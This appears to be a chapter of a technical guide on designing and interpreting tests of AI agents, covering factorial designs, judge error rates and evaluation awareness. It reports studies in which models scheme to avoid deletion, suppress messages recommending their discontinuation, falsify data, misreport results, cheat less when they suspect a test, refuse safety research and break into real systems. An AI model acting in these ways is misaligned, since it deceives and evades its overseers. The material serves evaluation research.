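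They tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with results for each type of change from five of the models. On Toolathlon, which involves long tasks across several applications, removing information from the request hurt performance by far the most, even though the agent could ask for what was missing. On APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, changes to the procedures hurt performance the most. Each model ran each version of a task only once, so small differences are unreliable, and the study did not inject faults such as timeouts. But the results contradict any general rule that the request is the least sensitive part of the context.

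## Varying the agent's situation factor by factor

An agent meets several conditions at once, and the effect of one may depend on the others. A factorial design varies these factors independently so that a tester can measure their effects together. A full factorial design runs every combination, such as the sick customer's twelve combinations of cabin, booking age and insurance. To estimate the effect of insurance, the tester subtracts the average failure rate of the six uninsured cases from that of the six insured ones. Both groups have the same combinations of cabin and booking age, so those factors cannot explain the difference. The tester can estimate the effects of cabin and booking age from the same twelve results.

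A simpler method is to choose a baseline and change one thing at a time. If the baseline is a new, insured economy booking, the tester runs it, then tries each of the other two cabins, then an older booking, then a booking without insurance. An assistant that rightly refuses to move a basic economy ticket but always cancels it instead would pass all five tests. It would break the policy only when the ticket is basic economy, more than 24 hours old and uninsured. The full design includes this case, which differs from the baseline in all three factors.

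Changing one factor can still answer a narrow question well. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without working tools on a fund-transfer task, while keeping the prompts and policies the same. Any difference in behaviour must come from access to the tools, at least under those prompts.

### When one factor changes the effect of another

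Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured an interaction between system instructions and the wording of a request. The models acted as email assistants that either blocked a message or let it through. Litvak made the system instructions neutral or security-minded, did the same with the request, and recorded the share of phishing emails that each model blocked:

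| Model | System instructions | With a neutral request | With a security-minded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Security-minded | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral | 45.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Security-minded | 97.8% | 93.1% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the security-minded request helped by 14.6 points under neutral system instructions and hurt by 12.8 points under security-minded ones. These effects average to a gain of 0.9 points, which looks like no effect. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, −12.8 − 14.6, or −27.4 points.

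Litvak concludes that the system instructions matter far more than the request, since their average effect on this model is 32.0 points, about 35 times as large. That ratio is misleading, because the request moved the result by about 13 points in either direction and the two movements cancelled out. (The table also leaves out false alarms. In a wider test of eleven models, security-first instructions led them to block 57% of legitimate emails on average.)

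Interactions between factors also mean that an effect measured from one baseline may not hold from another. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put agents in invented dilemmas, such as a conflict between a bank's interests and a client's, and counted how often the agents finished by choosing a harmful tool. They changed one factor at a time, starting from two baselines. Lowering the stakes cut the rate from 79.7% to 68.4% when the simulated environment rejected harmful actions outright, but raised it from 70.3% to 88.2% when the environment only gave severe warnings.

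Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the strictness of the feedback. They may be right, but the rates for one configuration give reason for doubt. Both experiments tested high stakes with severe warnings, using the same model and scenarios, and the rate was 90.8% in one and 70.3% in the other. Either something besides the feedback differed, or the rates vary a great deal between experiments. Crossing stakes with feedback in a single experiment would have given a clearer answer.

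### Running a fraction of the combinations

The number of runs in a full design grows quickly as factors are added. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six factors, including two coding agents and three levels of reasoning effort, and needs 144 runs to try each combination once.

A fractional design runs only a chosen subset of the combinations of factor settings. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components of a coding agent, each on or off, in eight of the sixteen combinations. To choose half of the combinations, a tester can write +1 for "on" and −1 for "off" and keep those whose four numbers multiply to +1. Each component is then on in four runs and off in four, and for any two components, each of the four pairs of settings occurs in two runs.

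In this half, the joint effect of any two components can't be distinguished from the joint effect of the other two. Halving the combinations works better with five on-off factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of how to train small models, uses 16 of 32 combinations and can separate the effects of each factor and each pair of factors, provided that interactions among three or more factors are small.

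### A bundle of changes

At the other extreme, a tester can change many factors at once. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared three versions of an agent's context in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 300 conversations of 25 turns each.

| Context | What it contains | Overall score | Critical failures per conversation |
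|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | A vague role, weak tool guidance, little reference material | 3.15 | 4.11 |
| Structured | A clear role, well-described tools, reference material, tidier organisation | 5.49 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | The structured context plus rules on refusal, escalation, confirmation and untrusted text | 5.16 | 1.56 |

Moving from poor to structured helped a great deal, but these results don't show which changes caused the improvement. Better tool descriptions might account for nearly all of it. The small decline from structured to hardened is just as hard to interpret, because one harmful rule could hide the benefit of several good ones.

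Bousetouane tries to separate the effects of the context's parts by having language models rate each context on seven criteria and correlating the ratings with behaviour. The rating for reference material, for example, correlated at 0.63 with resistance to making things up. But all seven ratings rose between the poor and structured contexts, so any of them would correlate with anything that improved at the same step. Even the ratings for guardrails and for protection against planted instructions more than doubled at that step, although the structured context was supposed to lack explicit safety hardening. The published table gives only the seven correlations that Bousetouane predicted, so readers cannot check whether these are any stronger than the others, such as the one between reference material and tool use.

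Testing several changes as a bundle is a fair way to find out whether a redesign helps overall. To learn which part matters, the tester could have treated the role, tool descriptions, reference material, organisation and length as five on-off factors. Sixteen combinations would separate their individual and pairwise effects, and the same 300 conversations would allow about 19 per combination.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

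Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran the largest factorial experiment of this kind, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They studied unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. In one of their eleven environments, an assistant picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a security analyst can fail to escalate an alert about an AI system copying itself elsewhere. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the behaviour.

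They varied twelve factors. Six are "strategic", because they affect whether misbehaving would serve a goal the model might have. The other six are for comparison.

| Factor | Values | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | 2 | Whether the system instructions give the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | 2 | Whether people in the scenario want something contrary to that goal |
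| Threat | 3 | Whether the AI faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Oversight | 2 | Whether someone will apparently review its actions |
| Efficacy | 2 | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything |
| Reasoning privacy | 8 | Who can supposedly read its reasoning |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | 5 | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage |
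| Independence instruction | 5 | From acting alone to deferring to humans |
| Reasoning instruction | 6 | How to think about the task |
| Filler | 2 | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Date | 8 | When the scenario takes place |
| Reasoning tag | 8 | The label the model puts around its reasoning |

These values allow more than seven million combinations, so the team drew a value for each factor at random in every run. Because the draws are independent, the other factors roughly balance out in a comparison between two values of one factor. The team left out a few factors in environments where they did not fit.

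The experiment produced 628,653 samples from 23 models, and 132,669 of them (21%) showed unsanctioned behaviour. These cases were very unevenly spread. GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of eleven environments, so nearly all the study's evidence about what influences GPT-5 comes from that environment.

### A worked odds ratio

Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effects with a logistic model, which works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 5% chance has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. The model is:

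`odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))`

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the twelve factors, each c is the fitted effect of a value, and b is a starting level for that model in that environment. Adding inside the exponential means multiplying outside it. If goal conflict has an effect of 0.69, it multiplies the odds by exp(0.69), or about 2. An odds ratio of 2 has these results at different starting rates:

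| Rate without the factor | Odds | Doubled odds | Rate with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% |

The increase ranges from 4.5 to 16.7 percentage points across the three rows, but in the model all three are the same effect. This suits rare behaviour, where a rise from 1% to 5% matters much more than a rise from 50% to 54%.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, but this figure is an odds ratio. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates only when the rates are low. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 5% to 7.3%, but a rate of 50% only to 60%.

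### What changed behaviour and what did not

Four factors had the largest effects. Goal instructions and goal conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour. Telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of reduced it, and so did telling the model to consult humans instead of acting independently. When goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect in a single model and environment, the effect went in the expected direction 92% of the time.

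The name of the reasoning tag made very little difference, though `SCRATCHPAD_REASONING` had a small effect on the most capable models. This tag is common in published alignment tests, and some researchers suspect that models have learned to act differently when it appears.

Adding more filler (irrelevant emails or alerts) had mixed effects. Anthropic's models misbehaved more, Meta's misbehaved less, Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's varied. An average over all the models would hide these differences.

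Some environments had additional factors, including the phrasing of the user's instructions. Rephrasing had practically no influence, but task-relevant details, such as whether a security alert sounded theatrical, had large effects. This is direct evidence that context can matter when wording does not. However, the rephrasings were minor and the outcome measured was misconduct, so the result does not contradict the finding by Chen and colleagues that indirect requests led agents to leave work undone.

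Much of the goal-conflict result comes from an environment in which a user asks the assistant to email an objection to a chip purchase, and not sending the email counts as misbehaviour. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. After Järviniemi and colleagues removed the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

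The strategic factors together explained slightly over half of the variation that the statistical model captured. For most individual language models, the share was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI acknowledges that these shares depend on which factors were chosen.

### Circular analysis

The first versions of the environments usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team had to revise them until some appeared. Revising a test until it produces a failure risks circular analysis.

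Suppose a tester writes 20 drafts of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the AI. The true failure rate is 5% in every draft, and the threat has no effect on it. The tester runs each draft 20 times and keeps the one that fails most often. There is about a 79% chance that at least one draft fails three or more times, a rate of 15% or above. If the tester then removes the threat from the chosen draft and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the failures.

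Rerunning the chosen draft with the threat in place would expose this mistake, but not a subtler one. After many revisions, a scenario's failure rate may depend on an accidental combination of details, so that almost any change lowers it. Removing the threat would then lower the failure rate for reasons unrelated to self-preservation.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision of an environment on randomly drawn combinations of factors, so that the environment could not become tuned to one combination. They also picked the models for these trials at random and registered their main questions and analysis in advance.

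Some risk remains because the team did not draw all values equally often. Goal conflict was present in 75% of the runs and a goal instruction in 89%, so revisions got more feedback from those conditions, which could exaggerate the conditions' effects. The team acknowledges this bias but considers it minor. The precautions also cannot make the environments typical, because the team chose environments that produced misbehaviour.

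### Models that suspect a test

For models whose reasoning they could read, the team had a language model search a sample of transcripts for signs that the model under test suspected it was being evaluated. Claude Opus 4.5 voiced this suspicion, or at least considered the possibility, in 30% of its sampled transcripts, with rates ranging from 2% to 69% across environments. For models from other companies, the few positive results were mistaken or ambiguous.

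The same logistic analysis for the three Claude 4.5 models showed that the factors also changed how often a model became suspicious. Goal conflict and threats at most doubled the odds of suspicion, though the scenarios often had long passages about them. The team was surprised that oversight and efficacy, which were usually much subtler, had effects of similar size.

This complicates the main results for those models. If a goal conflict makes a model suspect it is being tested, and that suspicion changes its behaviour, then the measured effect of conflict includes the effect of suspicion. In real use, a conflict might raise no suspicion and have a different effect. The team considered estimating how much suspicion itself changed behaviour, but the data were too weak.

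### What a model without interactions can miss

The logistic model has no interaction terms, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number, whatever values the other factors take. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for a few interactions, such as a larger effect of efficacy when the AI has a goal, and found nothing significant. They did not search further, because interactions are harder to estimate, would probably be smaller than the main effects, and might average out across models and environments.

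An interaction that averages out can still matter to a tester, because a failure happens in one agent under one set of conditions. A logistic model without interactions, fitted to Litvak's four results for Gemini 3 Flash, would predict that about 40% of phishing emails get through under neutral system instructions and 8% under security-minded ones, however the request is worded. But under the security-minded instructions, 1.5% got through with one wording of the request and 14.3% with the other.

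The AISI experiment suggests that the simple logistic model leaves something out. For a few pairs of language model and environment, the team ran the same combinations 30 times each to estimate how well anyone could predict behaviour from the settings. Even with extra factors specific to each environment, the logistic model captured only about half of this predictability on average. Interactions between factors may explain part of the rest, as may details the logistic model omitted, such as which transcripts a run used.

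### One tool, and 59% or 7%

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, found interactions large enough to see without a statistical model. They counted an agent as scheming if it covertly took a misaligned action, for example to avoid its own deletion. In four realistic settings, they varied properties of the agent (model, system instructions, tools) and of its environment (stakes, oversight, and how much the agent's work would affect the outcome). They ran each condition 100 times in three settings and 50 times in the fourth.

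Without special instructions, scheming was almost absent even when every incentive favoured it. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which falsified budget data in 3 of 100 runs after identifying its own deletion as the cheapest option. Adding instructions written to encourage initiative and goal pursuit raised the rate to 91%. Most instructions taken from real products left the rate near zero, but a passage from the Comet browser's instructions raised it to 59%.

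The team then kept the Comet passage and Gemini 3 Pro and changed other things:

| Change | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| File-editing tool removed | 7% |
| All tools removed | 63% |
| Threat of deletion removed | 3% |
| Agent's influence on the outcome removed | 7% |
| All incentives low | 1% |

The tool results are the strangest. The agent schemed less without the editing tool, but the rate recovered, rising 56 points, when the other tools were removed too. This suggests that losing the means to scheme does not explain the drop, and it shows that the effect of removing a tool depends on which others are present. Other models responded differently, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 schemed less when they had tools.

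Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes increased scheming. The agent's written reasoning suggested that this happened because the remark drew its attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. Hopman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were reacting to cues in the text more than following a coherent strategy.

Results like these mean that when a tester varies only the wording of the request, the fixed part of the test can decide the outcome. Suppose rewording has no effect on this agent. A campaign of 100 reworded requests would find about 59 failures with the original tools and incentives but about one with low incentives, and more than a third of the low-incentive campaigns would find none. The tester might then declare the agent safe even though it schemes in most runs when the stakes are higher. If wording does have an effect,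 Litvak's results suggest that the effect may even reverse when the system instructions change.

Testers who vary only the context face the same risk if they keep a single wording throughout. A design can vary both without adding runs. Ten rewordings under each of four contexts take 40 runs, the same number as 40 rewordings under one context, and give a first indication of whether the context changes the failure rate. To tell whether the context also changes the effect of a particular rewording, testers need to run each combination repeatedly.

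## Which failures under perturbation are real

Changing more things at once in a test covers more situations, but it also produces more tests that no agent could pass. For example, varying both a booking's age and the flight's date can produce a reservation made two hours ago for a flight that left last week. If each change has an independent 5% chance of making a test invalid, a test with five changes has a 23% chance of being invalid (1 − 0.95⁵). Agents will fail many of these invalid tests, so a tester who counts every failure may wrongly conclude that changing more things at once finds more faults.

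A failure counts against the agent only if five conditions hold:

| Condition | How an airline test can break it | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| The task is still solvable | No lookup ever returns the cabin, but the test requires the right decision about the ticket | That some sequence of permitted calls leads to the required result |
| The expected behaviour is known | Nobody has decided whether the assistant may upgrade a basic economy ticket first | That the accepted final states are on paper before the run |
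| The agent could have known better | Every record repeats the same false cabin | That contrary evidence can reach the agent before it acts |
| The situation is plausible | The customer has just booked a flight that left last week | That real records contain similar cases |
| The oracle is right | A judge marks a correct refusal as a failure | That people agree with the judge on a sample of runs |

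A tester can check for unsolvable tasks and tasks whose correct answer is undecided before running the agent. It is harder to determine whether the agent had enough information to act correctly, because that depends partly on what it looks up during the run.

### Evidence the agent could have seen

He and colleagues built SSCBench around this problem. It uses τ-bench's airline and retail environments and has four fault operators:

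- **ReturnDate** moves the return flight of a round trip to a date before the outbound flight.
- **PaySource** shows the wrong category of payment method.
- **ItemOption** changes an option of a product in an order, such as its colour.
- **WriteEffect** is the false success described earlier: the tool reports a change that never reached the reservation.

An agent adopts a fault if it treats the false information as true in a message or an action. Looking up a record to check the information does not count as adoption. A tester who says that an agent adopted a fault despite contrary evidence has to define that evidence. For He and colleagues, an observation is valid counterevidence only if it meets five requirements. Its source must be at least as authoritative as the faulty message. It must concern the same reservation or item, and the same state or request. The fault must not have altered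 it to agree with the false information. It must also be enough to contradict that information, given the information the agent already has.

The last requirement rules out some less obvious cases. For example, an agent can't use a product record that lists every available colour to identify a wrong colour in an order unless it can tell which variant the customer bought.

He and colleagues then compare when valid counterevidence has reached the agent in each run (T_E) with when the agent first uses the affected fact, correctly or not (T_S). Counterevidence is in time if T_E < T_S. They include a test case only after recording a permitted sequence of calls in which the evidence arrives in time, and they run an agent on the faulty version only if it has first solved the task without the fault.

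The study has 120 cases, 30 for each operator, and five agent configurations that differ in their model. These produced 1,191 faulted runs. Three of the models attempted each case three times, but the main analysis uses only first attempts:

| Operator | Adopted, with counterevidence before first use | Adopted, with counterevidence later or never |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 of 149 | No such runs |
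| PaySource | 89 of 150 | No such runs |
| ItemOption | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 |
| WriteEffect | 17 of 57 | 84 of 84 |

With the first two operators, the counterevidence came in the same tool result as the fault, but with the other two the agent usually had to look for it.

### What an adoption rate measures

Agents adopted the false success in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. In 17 of those 101 runs, they saw the unchanged reservation before they first used the false information. In 27 they saw it afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it.

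The 72% therefore shows that agents often pass on a false success message. It does not show that they ignore contrary evidence, because most had none when they spoke or acted. The figure for ignoring contrary evidence is 17 of 57, or 30%.

The difference affects how to fix the agent. The deepseek-v4-pro agent adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing the unchanged reservation. The gpt-5.6-luna agent saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. An instruction to read the reservation after every change might help the first agent a great deal, but it would not help an agent that reads the reservation and disregards it, as all five configurations did with the impossible return dates.

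Whether a failure to check is the agent's fault is debatable. The agents could have checked in every admitted case. But under the booking tool's contract, a success message means that the change has been saved, so an agent has reason to trust it. Adoption also depends heavily on the interface, so the adoption rate doesn't measure the agent alone. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with timely counterevidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and adoption rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

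Faking the later lookup as well makes the test unfair. When He and colleagues tried it, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to 56 of 56.

Agents that check early may also be more careful in other ways, so comparing runs with and without timely evidence does not establish that the evidence prevented adoption. He et al. therefore call these comparisons descriptive. The timing also varied by chance. Of 89 cases that the same agent attempted repeatedly, 11 moved from one timing category to another between attempts.

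In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came too late, the agent no longer endorsed the false success by the end of the run, but in 14 of the 17 where it came in time, the agent still did. Even an agent that corrects itself may not have undone what it did in the meantime, and only checking the database can show whether it has.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a campaign has 10,000 valid runs, of which 1% are real failures. The judge catches every one of them but also flags 2% of the good runs:

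- Real failures flagged: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Good runs flagged: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- All flagged runs: 298

The judge classifies 98% of the runs correctly, but two-thirds of the runs it flags as failures are not failures. The raw failure rate is 2.98%, three times the true rate.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total. If d is the share of real failures that the judge detects and f is the share of good runs that it flags by mistake, then:

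`true failure rate = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)`

Here that gives (0.0298 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from runs that people have also labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the reported confidence interval. When failures are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the tester puts f at 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate halves to 0.5%, and at 1.5% it rises to 1.5%. Estimating f to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 runs that people have labelled as good. The correction estimates only the total number of failures, so someone still has to read the 298 flagged runs to find the 100 real ones.

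The labelled runs must also resemble the ones under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, and the same caution applies to perturbations. In SSCBench, a language model that was told which fault to look for wrongly reported that the agent had adopted it in 5 of 32 clean runs. It made the same error in 16 of 20 faulted runs where the agent had not adopted the fault, apparently because it saw the fault in the transcript and mistook that for a failure by the agent. The samples are small, but a tester who measured false alarms only on clean runs would have expected a rate of 16% on these faulted runs, when it was 80%. Testing a wider range of perturbations, with more visible faults, could therefore produce more flags without any more failures.

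Judges can also miss some kinds of failure more often than others. A version of the diagnosis tool AgentRx adapted by He and colleagues detected at least 90% of cases where an agent accepted false information if counterevidence appeared at some point in the run, but only 9% if it never appeared. Counterevidence never appeared in more than half of the cases where an agent accepted a false success message.

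*Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) proposes a screening test for judges that corrupts their input by increasing amounts and checks whether their accuracy falls. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell significantly on all four text collections, but on only 49 of 138 tabular classification tasks. A judge whose accuracy doesn't fall when the numbers are scrambled may not be using them, which is a concern for agents whose tool results are mostly database records. A judge that passes the test can still raise false alarms.

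### ABTest and its 1,573 flags

In *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents and counted the false alarms. They took 400 problems that users of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI had reported on GitHub, and extracted 47 workflows and 128 operations that had gone wrong. A language model narrowed the possible pairs to 647 that fitted together. Each pair then became a test in a real code repository. One test tells the agent to run some checks, save two reports, delete one of them and confirm that the other is still there. In one run, the agent deleted the report, recreated it by running the checks again, and then tried to edit an unrelated file.

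Each test ran once on each of five combinations of agent and model, for 3,235 runs. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 anomalies. Two of the researchers reviewed every anomaly and confirmed 642, or 40.8%.

| Agent and model | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 376 | 87 | 23.1% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 334 | 95 | 28.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 327 | 175 | 53.5% |
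| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 277 | 166 | 59.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 259 | 119 | 45.9% |

The two combinations with the most flags had the fewest confirmed anomalies, so ranking by flags would have put them last instead of first.

If each flag stands for one run and the checks missed no real anomalies, the checks raised false alarms on 931 of 2,593 good runs, or 36%. Two in five flags were still correct because a fifth of all runs had real anomalies. If only 1% of runs had real anomalies, fewer than 3% of flags from the same checks would be correct.

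The confirmed anomalies also vary in severity. Dai and colleagues classed 368 of the 642 as minor, 140 as cases where the agent did not produce the expected result, and 134 as critical. They reran the tests for the critical anomalies and reproduced over 90%, so few of those were due to chance. The operation with the most confirmed anomalies, 19, asks the agent to satisfy conflicting instructions about its output. Whether such a run counts as a failure depends heavily on what the reviewers thought the agent should have done.

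*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. A language model flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed a subset of these and found that all of them were false positives. In most cases, the tested model had a reasonable justification for a less than ideal action.

Human reviewers also make the opposite mistake of taking a real failure for a false alarm. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The runs looked like false alarms because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported.

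### Whether the model suspects a test

Odd situations can also make a model suspect that it is being tested, as some scenarios in the AISI experiment did. The model might then behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it assumes its actions have no consequences.

Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well nine models could tell test transcripts from real use. They used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one; guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models, which scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

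These figures are best read as an upper bound, because the models were asked the question directly and may not consider it unprompted. The figures also depend on the transcripts used to represent real use. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote those transcripts explained 11% of the variation in the scores, when it should have explained none.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) groups the cues that a model is being tested into rigid formatting, resemblance to a known benchmark, and context that suggests someone is probing a particular ability. As its title indicates, larger models rely more on context. If that holds for agents, adding a few typos to the request will do little to make a staged scenario convincing.

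Souly and colleagues separated the realism of the environment from the realism of the task. They summarised real coding tasks from their own institute and ran them in a simulated coding environment. When models had to pick which of two transcripts came from a test, the best got 62% right and most did worse than chance, so the simulation was fairly convincing. But models easily picked out the sabotage scenarios in the same environment, often because the stakes were so high. More realistic tool results would not fix this. It may not invalidate the test, though, because a model given the same task in real use would have the same reason to be suspicious.

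A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Anthropic reports that such awareness in its later model Mythos 5 is "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models examined, with AUROC above 0.7.

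Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness that shaped a substantive choice in Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, and found it in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this does not measure how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, which is what a tester most needs to know.

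In one small experiment, peralice took an environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The experiment covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and the added line was more explicit than any accidental clue, but the check is easy to copy. If telling an agent that it is being tested changes its failure rate, the rate without that line may also depend on how real the test looks.

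### What an implausible test can still find

A failure that occurs in an odd situation can still reveal a real flaw, so not all such failures should be discarded. Miller and colleagues fed random characters to Unix utilities, and although this input was implausible, the crashes came from real bugs. Such a crash reveals a missing check, and more ordinary input or an attacker may trigger the same bug.

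SSCBench's impossible return dates support a similar argument for agents. A working airline database should never contain a trip that returns before it departs, but the agents accepted the date in all 149 runs. If they miss a contradiction within a single record, they are unlikely to notice a return date that is wrong by only a week.

Behaviour seen in artificial scenarios has also turned up in real use. In Souly and colleagues' tests, two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. The researchers then met the same refusals in their own work, though only twice. In one case, a researcher had asked for help formatting some text.

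Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a more serious case, four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted the signs that their surroundings were real. After such disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Dismissing the models' conduct because they believed it was only a test would have missed the real harm.

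In ordinary fuzzing, a programmer can trace a crash to a line of code and see which other inputs would reach it. Nobody can yet do that reliably for a language model, and a failure may depend on how odd the test case is. The tester can check this by making the case more plausible one detail at a time. For example, the impossible return date could become a possible one that conflicts with the date the customer gives. If the agent still fails, the plausible version is the better evidence. If it stops failing, the original result shows that the agent can fail in that way, but is weak evidence of how often customers would see the failure. Either way, the tester should confirm the result on fresh cases, because the analysis is circular if it relies on scenarios picked because they failed.

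## How much of the space a test suite covers

A campaign that finds no real failures may have tested a sound agent thoroughly, or it may have tested very little. Coverage, the share of possible inputs tested, should distinguish these cases, but natural language has no fixed total of possible inputs. The sick customer can ask for a new flight in endlessly many ways, so there is no way to calculate what share 1,000 rewordings cover. Huo and colleagues write that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a test suite is sufficient. Developers use their own judgment instead, for example by sampling trajectories or choosing a failure rate they can accept.

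### Finite sets in place of language

Testers can still measure coverage of other sets, listed below. Each set is finite, or becomes finite once the tester sets a limit, but an agent can fail even if the tests cover the whole set.

| What the tester counts | What full coverage guarantees | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code branches | Every branch of the agent's own code has run | The assistant moves a basic economy ticket, using the same code as for an economy ticket |
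| Tools | The assistant has called every tool | It skips a lookup that one customer's case requires |
| Tool sequences up to a set length | Every listed order of calls has occurred | It makes the usual calls for a ticket it should not change |
| Abstract states (classes of similar situations) | Some run has reached every class | It goes wrong only with uninsured tickets, and the classes ignore insurance |
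| Retrieved items | Every stored note has reached the context | It trusts a note that the reservation now contradicts |
| Skill rules | Every written rule has applied in some run | Two rules conflict when both apply |
| Pairs of seed and operator | Every operator has changed every seed it suits | It fails only when a vague request meets a truncated tool result |

Tools are the easiest set to count, but a list of the tools called is little help in finding calls that an agent should have made and did not. Five of the failures that Hui and colleagues found were of this kind. *ToFu* (2026), which fuzzes tools one at a time, acknowledges that some bugs may appear only after a sequence of individually valid calls.

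Coverage of call sequences is much harder to measure. The airline's 13 tools give 169 ordered pairs but 371,293 sequences of five calls, most of them senseless. Zhang and colleagues also record the arguments of each call, so the number of possible sequences has no practical limit. VeriGrey's search still works, because a fuzzer only has to recognise that a sequence is new, but testers cannot report what percentage of the possible sequences a campaign covered.

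### The mutation-obligation ratio

For perturbation tests, the most direct set to count is the pairs of seed and operator. Each pair that makes sense is an obligation, a variant that the tester ought to run:

`mutation-obligation ratio = pairs run at least once / pairs that apply`

Suppose a tester has the 26 sound airline tasks and five operators, which makes 130 task-operator pairs. If one operator removes the cabin field, and that makes no sense for six of the tasks, 124 obligations remain. If the tester has run 93 of them, the coverage ratio is 75%.

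The ratio depends on which operators the tester lists. With paraphrasing as the only operator, 26 runs give 100%. Adding the other four operators cuts the ratio for the same 26 runs to 21%. Listing more operators therefore lowers coverage without making the tests any worse, so two suites can be compared only if they use the same list. The ratio also counts a pair as covered after one variant, even though a paraphrase operator could produce countless others.

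Software testers also use "mutation" for faults they plant in a program to check whether its tests catch them. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) applies this method to ten agent workflows, producing 1,084 faulty versions with 14 operators that alter things such as which tools an agent may use and which agent it may delegate to. A reference suite that meets every obligation catches all the faulty versions, and the study uses it as an upper bound for comparing other suites. The study tests for regressions in the workflow, not the robustness of the model, so a perfect score would not show that the model understands an indirect request.

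### Branches that depend on the model's output

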